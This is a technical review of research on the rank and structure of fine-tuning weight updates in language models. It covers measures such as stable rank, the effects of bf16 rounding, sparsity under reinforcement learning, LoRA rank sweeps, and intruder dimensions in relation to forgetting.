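| Wikipedia | 9.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Python code | 9.4% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Wikipedia, words shuffled | 4.2% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 21.0% |
| Preferences | 5.3% | 5.8% | | |
| Preferences, half swapped | 5.5% | 5.7% | | |
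| Noise | 43.6% | 0.6% | 35.4% | 0.5% |

On Qwen, training on instructions, Wikipedia or code produces almost equally concentrated updates. On SmolLM2 the differences are small but real, since a second run with a new seed and data sample changed each value by at most 0.03 percentage points. Instructions still fall between the other two. The code runs took fewer than half as many optimiser steps because Python files are long, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference between code and instructions. When Altaf trained on code for as many steps as on instructions, the code updates became less concentrated and the difference grew.

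In the preference runs, the model trained on real preferences chose the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs, while the control model did so in 51%, which is about chance. Yet their updates had the same size and nearly the same stable rank. At least in this model, learning the preferences had almost no effect on either measure.

Shuffled text gave the most concentrated update, although a model can learn little from it beyond which words are common. Altaf checked whether this update mainly pushes the output towards frequent tokens. Its top directions line up with token frequency in the late layers, but so do those of the instruction and code updates, so this alignment doesn't explain why the shuffled-text update is more concentrated than the others.

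Another possibility is that the errors on shuffled text never shrink. The average training loss was 5.4 on shuffled text, compared with 2.2 on ordinary Wikipedia. A signal that repeats from step to step keeps growing until the model fits it. Nobody has tested this explanation.

These updates have the same shape but point in different directions. Altaf measured the overlap between the 16 strongest output directions of pairs of updates, where 1 means the same subspace. Two instruction runs on Qwen with different seeds overlapped by 0.32, runs on different kinds of data by 0.20 to 0.22, and random subspaces by 0.04. So fine-tuning uses some of the same output directions whatever the data. But the full updates have almost nothing in common across data types. Flattened into vectors, the instruction and code updates have a cosine of 0.003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

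The cosine also detects the preferences that the rank measures miss. It was 0.084 between two DPO runs with real labels and 0.001 between the second of these runs and the swapped control. The runs in each comparison shared 16% of their pairs. Altaf doesn't treat the difference as a clean measure of the preference signal, because there was only one swapped run.

These experiments have limits, most of which Altaf states. The models have at most 0.5 billion parameters and saw about two million tokens per pass. The preference result comes from one model, which learned the preferences only modestly. Most runs have only two seeds, and the shuffled-text run has one. The instruction runs computed the loss only on the answers, whereas the Wikipedia and code runs computed it on every token. The controls show that a concentrated update doesn't prove instruction or preference learning, but they don't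 establish how the update's shape would vary across data at the scale of commercial training.

### Thirteen released updates

Altaf also measured thirteen pairs of published models with up to 8 billion parameters, each pair consisting of a starting model and a further-trained version of it. The threshold count ranged from 91% to 99%, while the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. The table shows six of the pairs.

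| Update | Size relative to W0 | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise | Entries exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to instruct | 7.8% | 99.0% | 28.0% | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 98.0% | 8.2% | 37.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, base to maths specialist | 156% | 99.0% | 20.0% | 43.2% | 0.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 9.8% | 93.9% | 8.0% | 33.6% | 0.0% |
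| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 90.8% | 1.2% | 33.6% | 38.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 92.2% | 1.3% | 33.6% | 51.6% |

Each update has, on average, between 22 and 243 strong directions per matrix, meaning directions whose singular values exceed the largest one that a Gaussian matrix of the same shape and energy would have. The highest average is for Qwen3-8B, whose matrices have maximum ranks in the thousands, so 243 directions is a small share of what is possible but far more than the rank of a typical LoRA update.

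### Rounding, and a missing parent

The two smallest updates in the table look the most concentrated, but they are also the least reliable. Developers usually store released models in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. A stored weight changes only if training moves it by more than half the distance to the next number the format can represent, which is between 0.2% and 0.4% of the weight's value. The last two OLMo updates are 0.4% and 0.3% of the size of the weights, so rounding erased many of their changes, leaving 39% and 52% of the entries exactly zero.

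Rounding also adds error to the entries that do change. This error is a small, nearly random matrix of full rank, so the threshold count includes directions that training didn't produce. Altaf simulated the error for each pair and used its largest singular value as a floor, since rounding alone can't produce a stronger direction. In most pairs, at least 91% of the directions were above the floor. In the last two OLMo stages, only 13% and 3% were, so Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from them.

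In Altaf's first round of training, which kept the weights in bf16, between 77% and 98% of them never changed. The runs reported here kept the weights in 32-bit precision, and at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. The models that Mukherjee and colleagues analysed were all in bf16, so rounding may also have contributed to their near-full ranks, although nobody has measured how much.

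Another mistake is to compute ΔW by subtracting the wrong starting matrix W0. The OLMo SFT model was not fine-tuned from the main published version of the base model, which is the obvious choice for W0. The cosine between the two sets of weights is 0.00, so they don't even share a random initialisation. Altaf found the probable parent in a separate branch of the release, a mid-training checkpoint whose cosine with the SFT model is 0.995.

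No rank measure would have exposed the mistake. The stable rank is 8.0% of the maximum for the real update and 7.7% for the difference between the two unrelated models. That difference has a low stable rank because each trained matrix has a few strong directions, and subtracting one matrix from the other keeps both sets. Computing the cosine first catches the error with almost no effort.

### Where reinforcement learning moves the weights

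Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, re-examined the sparse updates of reinforcement learning with a test that takes the bf16 format into account. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. That rule can count a weight as unchanged when it has doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002, a difference of about 134 steps in bf16. With the better test, SFT still left only 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36% to 92%. But most of reinforcement learning's sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, because most of the "unchanged" weights had received updates too small for bf16 to record.

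Updates during reinforcement learning are small because the model trains on text that it generated itself. It already assigns high probability to this text, so each step changes its output probabilities only slightly. Zhu and colleagues show that this also limits the change in the weights. If K is the most that a step may shift the output distribution (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and μ is the lowest curvature of that divergence along the step, the size of the step is at most about √(2K/μ). This bound doesn't imply that the change is low-rank, because a small matrix can have any rank.

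An experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues supports the idea that the number of weights that change depends more on how familiar the text is to the model than on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers left 69% to 91% of the weights unchanged, much like reinforcement learning. Preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues then examined which weights do change. They approximated each pretrained matrix by its strongest singular directions and called the largest entries of that approximation principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and weights of small magnitude more often. Rounding partly explains why small weights changed more often, since bf16 can represent finer changes to smaller numbers.

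It doesn't explain the results of a training experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Learning was slowest when only the principal half of the weights could change. When only the non-principal and small weights could change, about 70% of the total, learning closely followed the course of unrestricted training.

They took this as evidence that the structure of the pretrained matrix steers the updates. To test this, they scrambled some layers in ways that leave the model's output unchanged. In those layers, the positions of the changed weights no longer matched those from an ordinary run, while in the other layers the match stayed high. They call this strong causal evidence, but it seems weaker, because scrambling moves the stored quantities to different positions in the matrix. The positions would therefore stop matching even if the updates kept following the same quantities.

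Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, found no clean split to match the claim that SFT targets the strong pretrained directions and reinforcement learning avoids them. They studied twelve post-training sequences, covering eight model families and models of up to 14 billion parameters. They wrote each ΔW in terms of the singular directions of W0 and separated it into three parts: changes in the strength of existing directions, new links between existing input and output directions, and anything outside those directions. The share of the first part did not reliably distinguish SFT from reinforcement learning.

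Qi and colleagues also report that the singular values of W hardly changed under either method, with a cosine above 0.9999 between the lists of values before and after. This doesn't contradict the larger spectral shifts that Zhu and colleagues measured under SFT, because a cosine of 0.9999 still allows the spectrum to drift by about 1.4% and isn't affected by uniform rescaling.

A more puzzling disagreement concerns two 14-billion-parameter models that both groups examined, one trained by SFT and one by reinforcement learning from a common starting point. Qi and colleagues describe the two updates as nearly identical in direction and size. Zhu and colleagues found that SFT had left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and reinforcement learning 68.3%. But Zhu and colleagues list the starting model as Qwen3-14B-Base, while Qi and colleagues list Qwen3-14B, which had already gone through post-training.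 If the base model is the true starting point, both updates that Qi and colleagues computed include the whole difference between the two releases, which would make almost any pair of runs look alike. This would be the same problem that Altaf found in OLMo.

In the training sequences that Qi and colleagues studied, the change made by reinforcement learning after SFT was only 0.4% to 17% as large as the total change. The links that reinforcement learning added between existing directions were almost perpendicular to those that SFT had added, and in half of the cases slightly reversed them. A rank measured over the whole pipeline therefore mostly describes the SFT stage, and could fail to show whether the reinforcement-learning change was low-rank or high-rank.

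### How far can an update be cut?

Finding the functional rank of an update requires truncating it and running the model. Ryu, Seo and Yoo did this to save storage in *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals* (2023). They fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model with matrices 1,024 wide, on eight language-understanding tasks, then replaced each ΔW with its best low-rank approximation. They also tried keeping every direction and storing each entry at lower precision. The table shows results for two of the tasks, MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and SST-2 (whether a sentence from a film review is positive), and the average over all eight.

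| What they stored | Storage | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full update | 1.36 GB | 90.1 | 96.3 | 89.4 |
| 8 directions per matrix | 20 MB | 83.7 | 95.4 | 86.2 |
| 32 directions | 70 MB | 88.6 | 96.0 | 88.2 |
| 128 directions | 270 MB | 90.0 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| All directions, 4 bits per entry | 169 MB | 90.1 | 96.2 | 89.3 |
| All directions, 2 bits per entry | 85 MB | 37.9 | 94.0 | 71.0 |

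Eight of 1,024 directions were nearly enough for SST-2. Similarly, the recurrent network of Schuessler and colleagues needed ten directions to classify film reviews. MNLI needed more than 32. Ryu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the amount of training, since MNLI and one other demanding task took about 37 times longer to train than the rest. The fine-tuned models also had a newly trained output layer, which Ryu and colleagues stored in full. The table has no score for a model with that layer and no ΔW, so it doesn't show how much even the first eight directions contributed.

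An update can compress well without having low rank by any measure. Storing all directions at 4 bits per entry took less space than keeping 128 directions and gave a better average. Later methods moved away from plain truncation. According to Altaf's summary, Delta-CoMe (2024) gives the strongest directions more bits and the weaker ones fewer, because cutting the weak ones hurt performance. BitDelta (2024) keeps only the sign of each entry and one scale per matrix, with little loss. If the entries of an update were Gaussian, their signs and a single scale would hold 2/π of its energy, or 64%, whatever its rank.

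In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) removed the weaker directions from updates to undo the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's other abilities. They fully fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on seven tasks each and treated each ΔW as a few strong directions plus random noise. They removed every direction with a singular value below the cut-off that Gavish and Donoho derived for separating a low-rank signal from noise, which is 2.86 times the median singular value for a square matrix. The trimmed models kept an average of 97.3% of the fine-tuned score on the target task and recovered 81% of the accuracy they had lost on other tests during fine-tuning.

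That 97.3% is a share of the whole score rather than of the improvement. A model that rose from 80% to 84% and then fell back to 81.7% would keep 97.3% of its score but lose more than half of its gain. The weak directions also held some useful changes, since the trimmed models kept only 73% of the gains that fine-tuning had made on some tests outside the target task.

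## How small a rank is enough for LoRA, and does it find the same change?

Truncating a finished update shows how many of its directions the model needs. LoRA limits the rank before training starts, so the optimiser has to find a good change within that limit. This may require a higher rank than truncation suggests, because training may need more directions to reach a change than are needed to store it. An adapter that matches full fine-tuning on a test may also have changed the weights quite differently.

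### How LoRA builds the change

For a pretrained m×n matrix W0, LoRA trains an m×r matrix B and an r×n matrix A, which together form an adapter. The layer then uses

W = W0 + (α/r)BA.

W0 stays frozen. A starts with small random entries and B starts at zero, so ΔW is zero at first and the model behaves as it did before fine-tuning. The rank of BA can't exceed r, so training needs no separate rank constraint. The constant α scales the change.

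Each attention query matrix in GPT-3 is 12,288×12,288 and has about 151 million entries. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 196,608 numbers, or 0.13% as many. The optimiser needs gradients and running averages only for these numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), who introduced the method in *LoRA*, used adapters of this kind to cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

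The factored form changes the path of training from the first step. Let G be the gradient with respect to W. The gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ and the gradient for A is (α/r)BᵀG, which is zero while B is zero. As the derivation in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* shows, one step of plain gradient descent therefore gives

ΔW = −η(α/r)² · G A₀ᵀA₀,

where A₀ is the random starting value of A. Full fine-tuning would give −ηG. Up to a constant, the factor A₀ᵀA₀ projects the gradient's input directions onto the r random directions in A₀. With 4,096 inputs and r = 16, that subspace holds on average 0.4% of the squared length of any given direction. A can turn towards the useful inputs only after B has grown.

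Dividing BA by r means the rank has almost no effect early in training. BA is a sum of r outer products, and with Adam each has the same expected size after the first step, so their average does not depend on r. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, the early learning curves for different ranks were so close that the researchers suspected a bug.

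### Few adjustable numbers do not imply low rank

The idea behind LoRA came from experiments that limited fine-tuning in another way. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained only d numbers and used a fixed random projection to spread them over all of a model's weights. They then looked for the intrinsic dimension, the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning.

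For RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, the intrinsic dimension was 207 on MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) and 774 on QQP (whether two questions mean the same). For the smaller and older BERT-Base, it was 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa model themselves and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell as pretraining continued. Larger pretrained models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions on MRPC.

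The 90% criterion is lenient. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, 76.5% counts as success.

These results inspired Hu and colleagues to hypothesise that the weight change has a low "intrinsic rank", but a low intrinsic dimension doesn't imply a low rank. Suppose fine-tuning adjusts a single number t and adds tR to the weights, where R is a fixed random matrix. The intrinsic dimension is one, but the change has full rank for any nonzero t. The random projection in the RoBERTa experiments spreads each of its 207 numbers over the whole model, so the change to each matrix almost certainly had full rank. Conversely, even a rank-one change to a single GPT-3 query matrix takes 24,576 numbers. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a survey by Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), describes the low rank of the update as a postulate of LoRA.

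### Rank one on GPT-3

Hu and colleagues tested the hypothesis by measuring performance. They trained adapters for GPT-3's attention matrices on WikiSQL (turning questions into database queries) and MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Full fine-tuning scored 73.8% on WikiSQL and 89.5% on MNLI.

| Matrices adapted | Task | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
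| Query | WikiSQL | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| Query and value | WikiSQL | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| All four attention matrices | WikiSQL | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |
| Query and value | MNLI | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.4 |

WikiSQL scores vary between runs by about half a point, so the differences within each of the last two WikiSQL rows are mostly noise. The choice of which matrices to adapt mattered more than the rank. Rank 1 in the query and value matrices scored higher than rank 64 in the query matrices alone, with 1/32 as many parameters.

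The sweep shows that a low-rank change is enough for these two tasks, but not that full fine-tuning of GPT-3 produced a low-rank change. Hu and colleagues also wrote that if the new task were in a different language from the pretraining text, retraining the whole model could certainly beat LoRA with a small rank.

Their second argument came from the directions that adapters learn. In adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 for the same matrix, the strongest input directions of A overlapped a good deal and the others did not, which suggested to them that the others were mostly noise. However, for any invertible matrix V, the factors BV⁻¹ and VA give exactly the same update as B and A, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes. The ranking of directions within A can therefore change while ΔW stays the same, which weakens the comparison. Comparing the singular vectors of the product BA would avoid the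 problem.

### Where small ranks fall behind

The GPT-3 tasks were easy compared with learning to program. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues trained adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on every attention and feed-forward matrix of Llama-2-7B, after searching for the best learning rate for each method. They tested the models on HumanEval (writing short programs) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The table gives the fraction of problems each method solved at or near its best.

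| Training data | Tokens | Test | LoRA, r = 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code instructions | 73 million | HumanEval | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Maths instructions | 103 million | GSM8K | 0.634 | 0.642 |
| Raw code | 20 billion | HumanEval | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Maths web pages | 20 billion | GSM8K | 0.203 | 0.293 |

After 4 billion tokens of raw text, full fine-tuning already did about as well as the best adapter, or better. On instructions, rank 256 was enough to match full fine-tuning, but lower ranks sometimes fell short. After four passes over the code instructions, rank 16 scored 0.358 and rank 64 scored 0.417, but on the maths instructions rank 64 reached 0.624. Biderman and colleagues suggest this is because English maths problems are closer to the pretraining text than code is. On a general mixture of instructions, even low ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality,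 maths and academic knowledge.

Thinking Machines Lab reached a conclusion more favourable to LoRA, mainly because it studied smaller amounts of data. It tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, chose the best learning rate for each rank, and measured loss instead of test scores. The supervised datasets were Tulu3, which contains instructions, and OpenThoughts3, which contains worked reasoning. At high ranks, LoRA's loss closely followed that of full fine-tuning. At low ranks, it did so at first and then fell more slowly, without hitting a fixed floor. The lower the rank, the earlier this slowdown began. In a model with one billion parameters, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which suggests how noisy the comparison is.

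Besides rank, it mattered which matrices LoRA covered and how large the batches were. LoRA had to cover the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter of rank 256 did worse than a feed-forward adapter of rank 128, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. Raising the rank did not help, because this gap comes from training a product of two matrices and not from having too few directions.

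The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods at the same rate will handicap one of them.

### Counting bits

Thinking Machines Lab explains these limits by comparing the information in the training data with the number of parameters in the adapter. Its clearest example is a reinforcement learning run with 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. If each attempt yields one bit, right or wrong, the run supplies about 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter for all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits. Earlier experiments on knowledge storage found a capacity of two bits per parameter. At that rate, the adapter could hold nearly twenty times as much information as the run supplies.

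One bit per attempt is an upper limit. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, each attempt gives 0.29 bits on average, and if it never solves the problem, its attempts give none. The limit also depends on the algorithm. In policy-gradient training, which Thinking Machines Lab used, the reward enters each update as a single number that multiplies the gradient of the model's own text. Given the model, that text holds no information about which answers are right. Thinking Machines Lab notes that other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as training a model to predict what it will observe, could extract far more from an attempt.

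A more basic problem is that the number of bits a run learns doesn't determine the rank of the weight change it needs. Suppose a training run only decides whether to add one fixed full-rank matrix to W0. That decision is a single bit, but no rank-one adapter can represent the added matrix. The bit count shows that a rank-one adapter has enough parameters to hold the information in the rewards. Only experiments can show that some rank-one change works well and that training finds it.

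The supervised version of the argument is even looser. It allows about one bit per token, which is enough to memorise the text and more than a model needs to learn what is useful in it. An adapter for all the matrices of Llama-2-7B has about 2.5 million parameters per unit of rank, so at two bits per parameter a rank-256 adapter can hold about 1.3 billion bits. The runs on 20 billion tokens far exceeded this, and LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning, as the argument predicts. But the code instructions came to only 73 million tokens. Rank 16 could hold about 80 million bits and rank 64 about 320 million, yet both did much worse than rank 256, so storage can't be the reason in that case. How fast a low-rank adapter learns, or how far the task is from the pretraining data, probably matters as well.

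### Reinforcement learning at low and high rank

Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, to train Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and the harder MATH problems, and Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, which is harder still. With the best learning rate for each setting, rank-one LoRA reached the same peak performance as full fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH, and the DeepMath training curves were almost identical for full fine-tuning and LoRA of different ranks.

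Others have reproduced part of this. In Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results, a rank-one adapter on the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 matched the training reward curve of full fine-tuning over 500 steps, though this did not test performance on new problems. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B in both supervised and reinforcement learning when data were scarce, and that its best learning rate was again about ten times higher.

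A rank can also be too high. In *Structure Over Scale*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems. They used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards each answer by how much better it is than the group's average. The model had no supervised warm-up, so it had to learn the output format and the reasoning at the same time.

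| LoRA rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

The low-rank results on the left of the table fit the bit count. With eight answers per problem, one pass supplies at most about 43,000 bits, which should fit easily in the 2.7 million parameters of a rank-one adapter. On the right of the table, high ranks did harm, whereas extra rank in the supervised sweeps at worst brought no gain. Sampling more answers per problem did not fix the problem at rank 256, and larger batches made things worse. Rank 64 worked with batches of 64 but collapsed with batches of 128 and 256, under two different random seeds. Because each run made a single pass, larger batches also meant fewer steps (168 instead of 674 at the largest), so the experiment doesn't show whether the batch size or the number of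 steps did the harm.

Thinking Machines Lab used the same model and the wider DeepMath set without any collapse, so high rank alone can't cause it. Kazakov and Javat blame the combination of batch size, number of steps and learning-rate schedule. In their setting, a constant learning rate, which Thinking Machines Lab used throughout, made every method collapse at once. Their choice to keep α at 32 for all ranks doesn't explain the collapse by itself, because Thinking Machines Lab also used 32, although Biderman and colleagues found that a rank-256 adapter did much better with α = 512 than with α = 32 at every learning rate. So far, the evidence for the collapse comes from one group's runs of one model. On Llama 3.1 8B and another 8-billion-parameter model, Kazakov and Javat's best LoRA scored under 3%, so LoRA hardly learned the task.

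They also trained QuanTA adapters, which build ΔW from a network of small tensors, so a few million parameters can produce a change of nearly full rank. QuanTA reached 84.0% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 79.3% for the best LoRA. Like the random subspaces of Aghajanyan and colleagues, it uses few parameters without restricting ΔW to a low rank.

An earlier abstract of *Structure Over Scale* attributed the collapse to degenerate solutions that earn reward without coherent reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with an accuracy below 5%, since most of the reward was for correct answers. The later version claims only that collapsed adapters concentrate their energy in a few directions, and adds that effective rank alone does not determine how good a model is.

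### Adapters use fewer directions than they have

Concentration of this kind is common in adapters that work well. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping, in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, trained RoBERTa models on three language-understanding tasks with every rank from 1 to the full width of the matrices, and chose the best learning rate for each. The stable rank of ΔW stayed in a narrow range as r grew. Full-rank LoRA can represent any change that full fine-tuning can make, but the change it learned often did not come close to the one full fine-tuning learned.

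Accuracy held up while the stable rank of the whole matrix W0 + ΔW stayed near that of W0. It fell once the gap between the two passed a threshold, which differed between tasks and models. Awofeso and colleagues conclude that LoRA works because it stays effectively low-rank, not because higher ranks bring it closer to full fine-tuning. Their sweep doesn't show that this is the cause, though, because a run that is failing for another reason could also move the stable rank away from its starting value.

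Part of the concentration comes from multiplying A and B, which amplifies any unevenness in their singular values when their directions match. For example, if A and B each have singular values 2 and 1 along matching directions, each has a stable rank of 1.25. Their product has singular values 4 and 1 and a stable rank of 1.06.

The scaling constant α also affects the effective rank of the update. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI with r = 768, the full width of its matrices. With α = 2r, the entropy effective rank of ΔW was above 100. With α fixed at 8 for all ranks, it was below 50, close to that of adapters with far lower nominal rank. Full fine-tuning gave more than 400. We therefore can't infer much about the shape of an adapter's update from its nominal rank unless we also know α.

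How effective rank changes also depends on the kind of training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained rank-16 adapters on eight Llama and Qwen models. They computed effective rank from the entropy of the energy shares pᵢ, so their values are not comparable with those of the entropy measure used so far. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, effective rank fell throughout training at every learning rate. In supervised fine-tuning, it fell at very small and very large learning rates, but at moderate rates it began to rise after about 25 steps. The moderate rates also gave the best scores for the models that supervised fine-tuning improved.

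To find the cause, they changed supervised training into GRPO one ingredient at a time:

- Replacing the reference answers with the model's own correct answers left the pattern as it was.
- Subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward produced the steady fall.
- Adding the remaining parts of GRPO, including fresh sampling during training, changed little.

Answers to the same problem share much of their gradient, and subtracting the average cancels most of the shared part. In a simplified model that Liu and colleagues analysed, this weakens the gradient noise that would otherwise spread the update over more directions. This also affects how to interpret the collapse at high rank, because if GRPO concentrates the updates of healthy rank-16 adapters, a concentrated update is not by itself a sign of failure.

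### The strong directions and the tail

An adapter may depend on more than the few strong directions that hold most of its energy. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, trained rank-64 adapters on preference data and split each update into its 16 strongest directions and the other 48. In their main example, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the effective rank fell early in training, partly recovered and then levelled off. Across twelve combinations of model, algorithm and data, a few directions became stronger than the rest, but a visible tail of weaker ones remained.

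They loaded the two parts separately into the original model. With only the tail, the model behaved almost as it had before training, while the strong part alone produced most of the change in behaviour. They also trained two adapters on different mixtures of problems, one favouring quick answers and the other step-by-step work, and swapped their tails. Each hybrid behaved like the adapter that supplied its strong directions.

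Some of this asymmetry is expected, because the tail is defined as the weakest directions. The more informative test restricted which directions an adapter could learn in. Adapters trained only in the strong directions improved but fell short of the full adapter, especially on problems unlike the training data. Adapters trained only in the tail gained little. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the strong directions are not enough to learn the behaviour, even though they dominate it after training.

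LoRA may need a higher rank to find a solution reliably than to express it. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) gives one theoretical reason. It shows, under its assumptions, that the loss has no spurious local minima when the adapter's rank exceeds the rank of the target change by a large enough factor. A spurious local minimum is a point where every small step raises the loss even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

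### Intruder dimensions

Researchers sometimes use a large adapter as a substitute for full fine-tuning. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), for example, used rank 256 throughout, on the expectation that the results would be representative of full fine-tuning. Equal scores would not be enough to justify this if the two methods changed the weights differently. At small ranks the changes must differ, because a small adapter cannot reproduce the long tail of singular values in full fine-tuning updates.

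Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for the difference in the trained matrix W. They took its ten strongest singular vectors and called one an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of W0 was below a threshold ε. They tested RoBERTa-base models they had trained on six classification tasks, the Llama-2-7B models of Biderman and colleagues, and publicly released LLaMA-7B models trained to follow instructions.

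Models trained with LoRA had many intruders at ranks up to at least 256 in Llama-2-7B and up to 16 in RoBERTa. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none, even when ε was between 0.6 and 0.9. The LoRA and fully fine-tuned RoBERTa models had nearly the same accuracy, so a worse fit to the task does not explain the difference. Intruders disappeared at high rank, and a rank-2048 adapter for maths on Llama-2-7B looked much like full fine-tuning.

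Fine-tuning can produce a low cosine just by mixing the singular vectors of W0. If it mixes four neighbouring ones equally, the result has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them but still lies in their span. A mixture whose cosine with every old vector is below 0.2 must involve more than 25 of them. The low-rank RoBERTa adapters had intruders even at low thresholds, so mixing among a few neighbours can't explain all the intruders.

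The rank limit itself makes intruders likely. A change of size 1 that fits in one direction has a singular value of 1. Spread evenly over 400 directions, it has 400 singular values of 0.05, each far less likely to stand out among the existing ones. Hu and colleagues' published figures for GPT-3 support this. One rank-4 change to a query matrix had a size of 6.9, while W0 had a size of only 0.32 within the directions that the change used, so training had made a large change where the pretrained matrix was nearly zero. The largest of the change's four singular values must be at least about 3.5, and the energy of W0 implies that fewer than 300 of its 12,288 singular values can be that large.

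Higher learning rates produced more intruders, and more training data did the same at rank 8, up to a limit. Freezing A with equal singular values and training only B produced far fewer, which fits the arithmetic of the product BA. Four variants of LoRA all had intruders, and the random seed made no difference. LoRA and full fine-tuning differ less outside the top ten vectors. Across whole matrices of the models trained on code, Shuttleworth and colleagues found similar numbers of intruders with both methods.

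### Do intruders cause forgetting?

Fine-tuning can damage abilities the model already had. After Llama-2-7B was trained on raw code, its average score on three unrelated reasoning tests was 0.617 with a rank-256 adapter and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. After training on the maths data, the two scores were almost equal at rank 256. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found less forgetting with LoRA in RoBERTa, where both methods had learned the task equally well, so learning less is not the only reason LoRA forgets less.

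LoRA models with more intruders tend to forget more. Among rank-8 adapters trained on MNLI with different learning rates and training times, the rank correlation between forgetting and the number of intruders was 0.97. Among the Llama-2 models it was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either group. LoRA models trained with the highest learning rates had many intruders and forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model.

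To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they multiplied the singular value of the strongest intruder in each matrix by a factor λ below 1. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on the new task and in forgetting.

| Model, task and rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI, r = 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −8.3 | −14.5 |
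| RoBERTa, QQP, r = 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, maths, r = 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, maths, r = 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, code, r = 16 | −0.1 | −13.2 | −1.6 | −37.5 |

A modest reduction removed a good part of the forgetting with almost no loss in task performance. Larger reductions hurt the performance of the smallest adapters, because the task also depends on their few directions. Forgetting increased when a neighbouring singular vector inherited from W0 was shrunk instead.

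That comparison shows that intruders differ from pretrained directions, which is expected because the model depends on the pretrained ones. A stricter control would shrink the rest of ΔW by an equal amount, because moving any part of the weights back towards W0 should undo some forgetting. In a rank-one adapter, the intruder is nearly the whole update, so shrinking it is nearly the same as shrinking all of ΔW.

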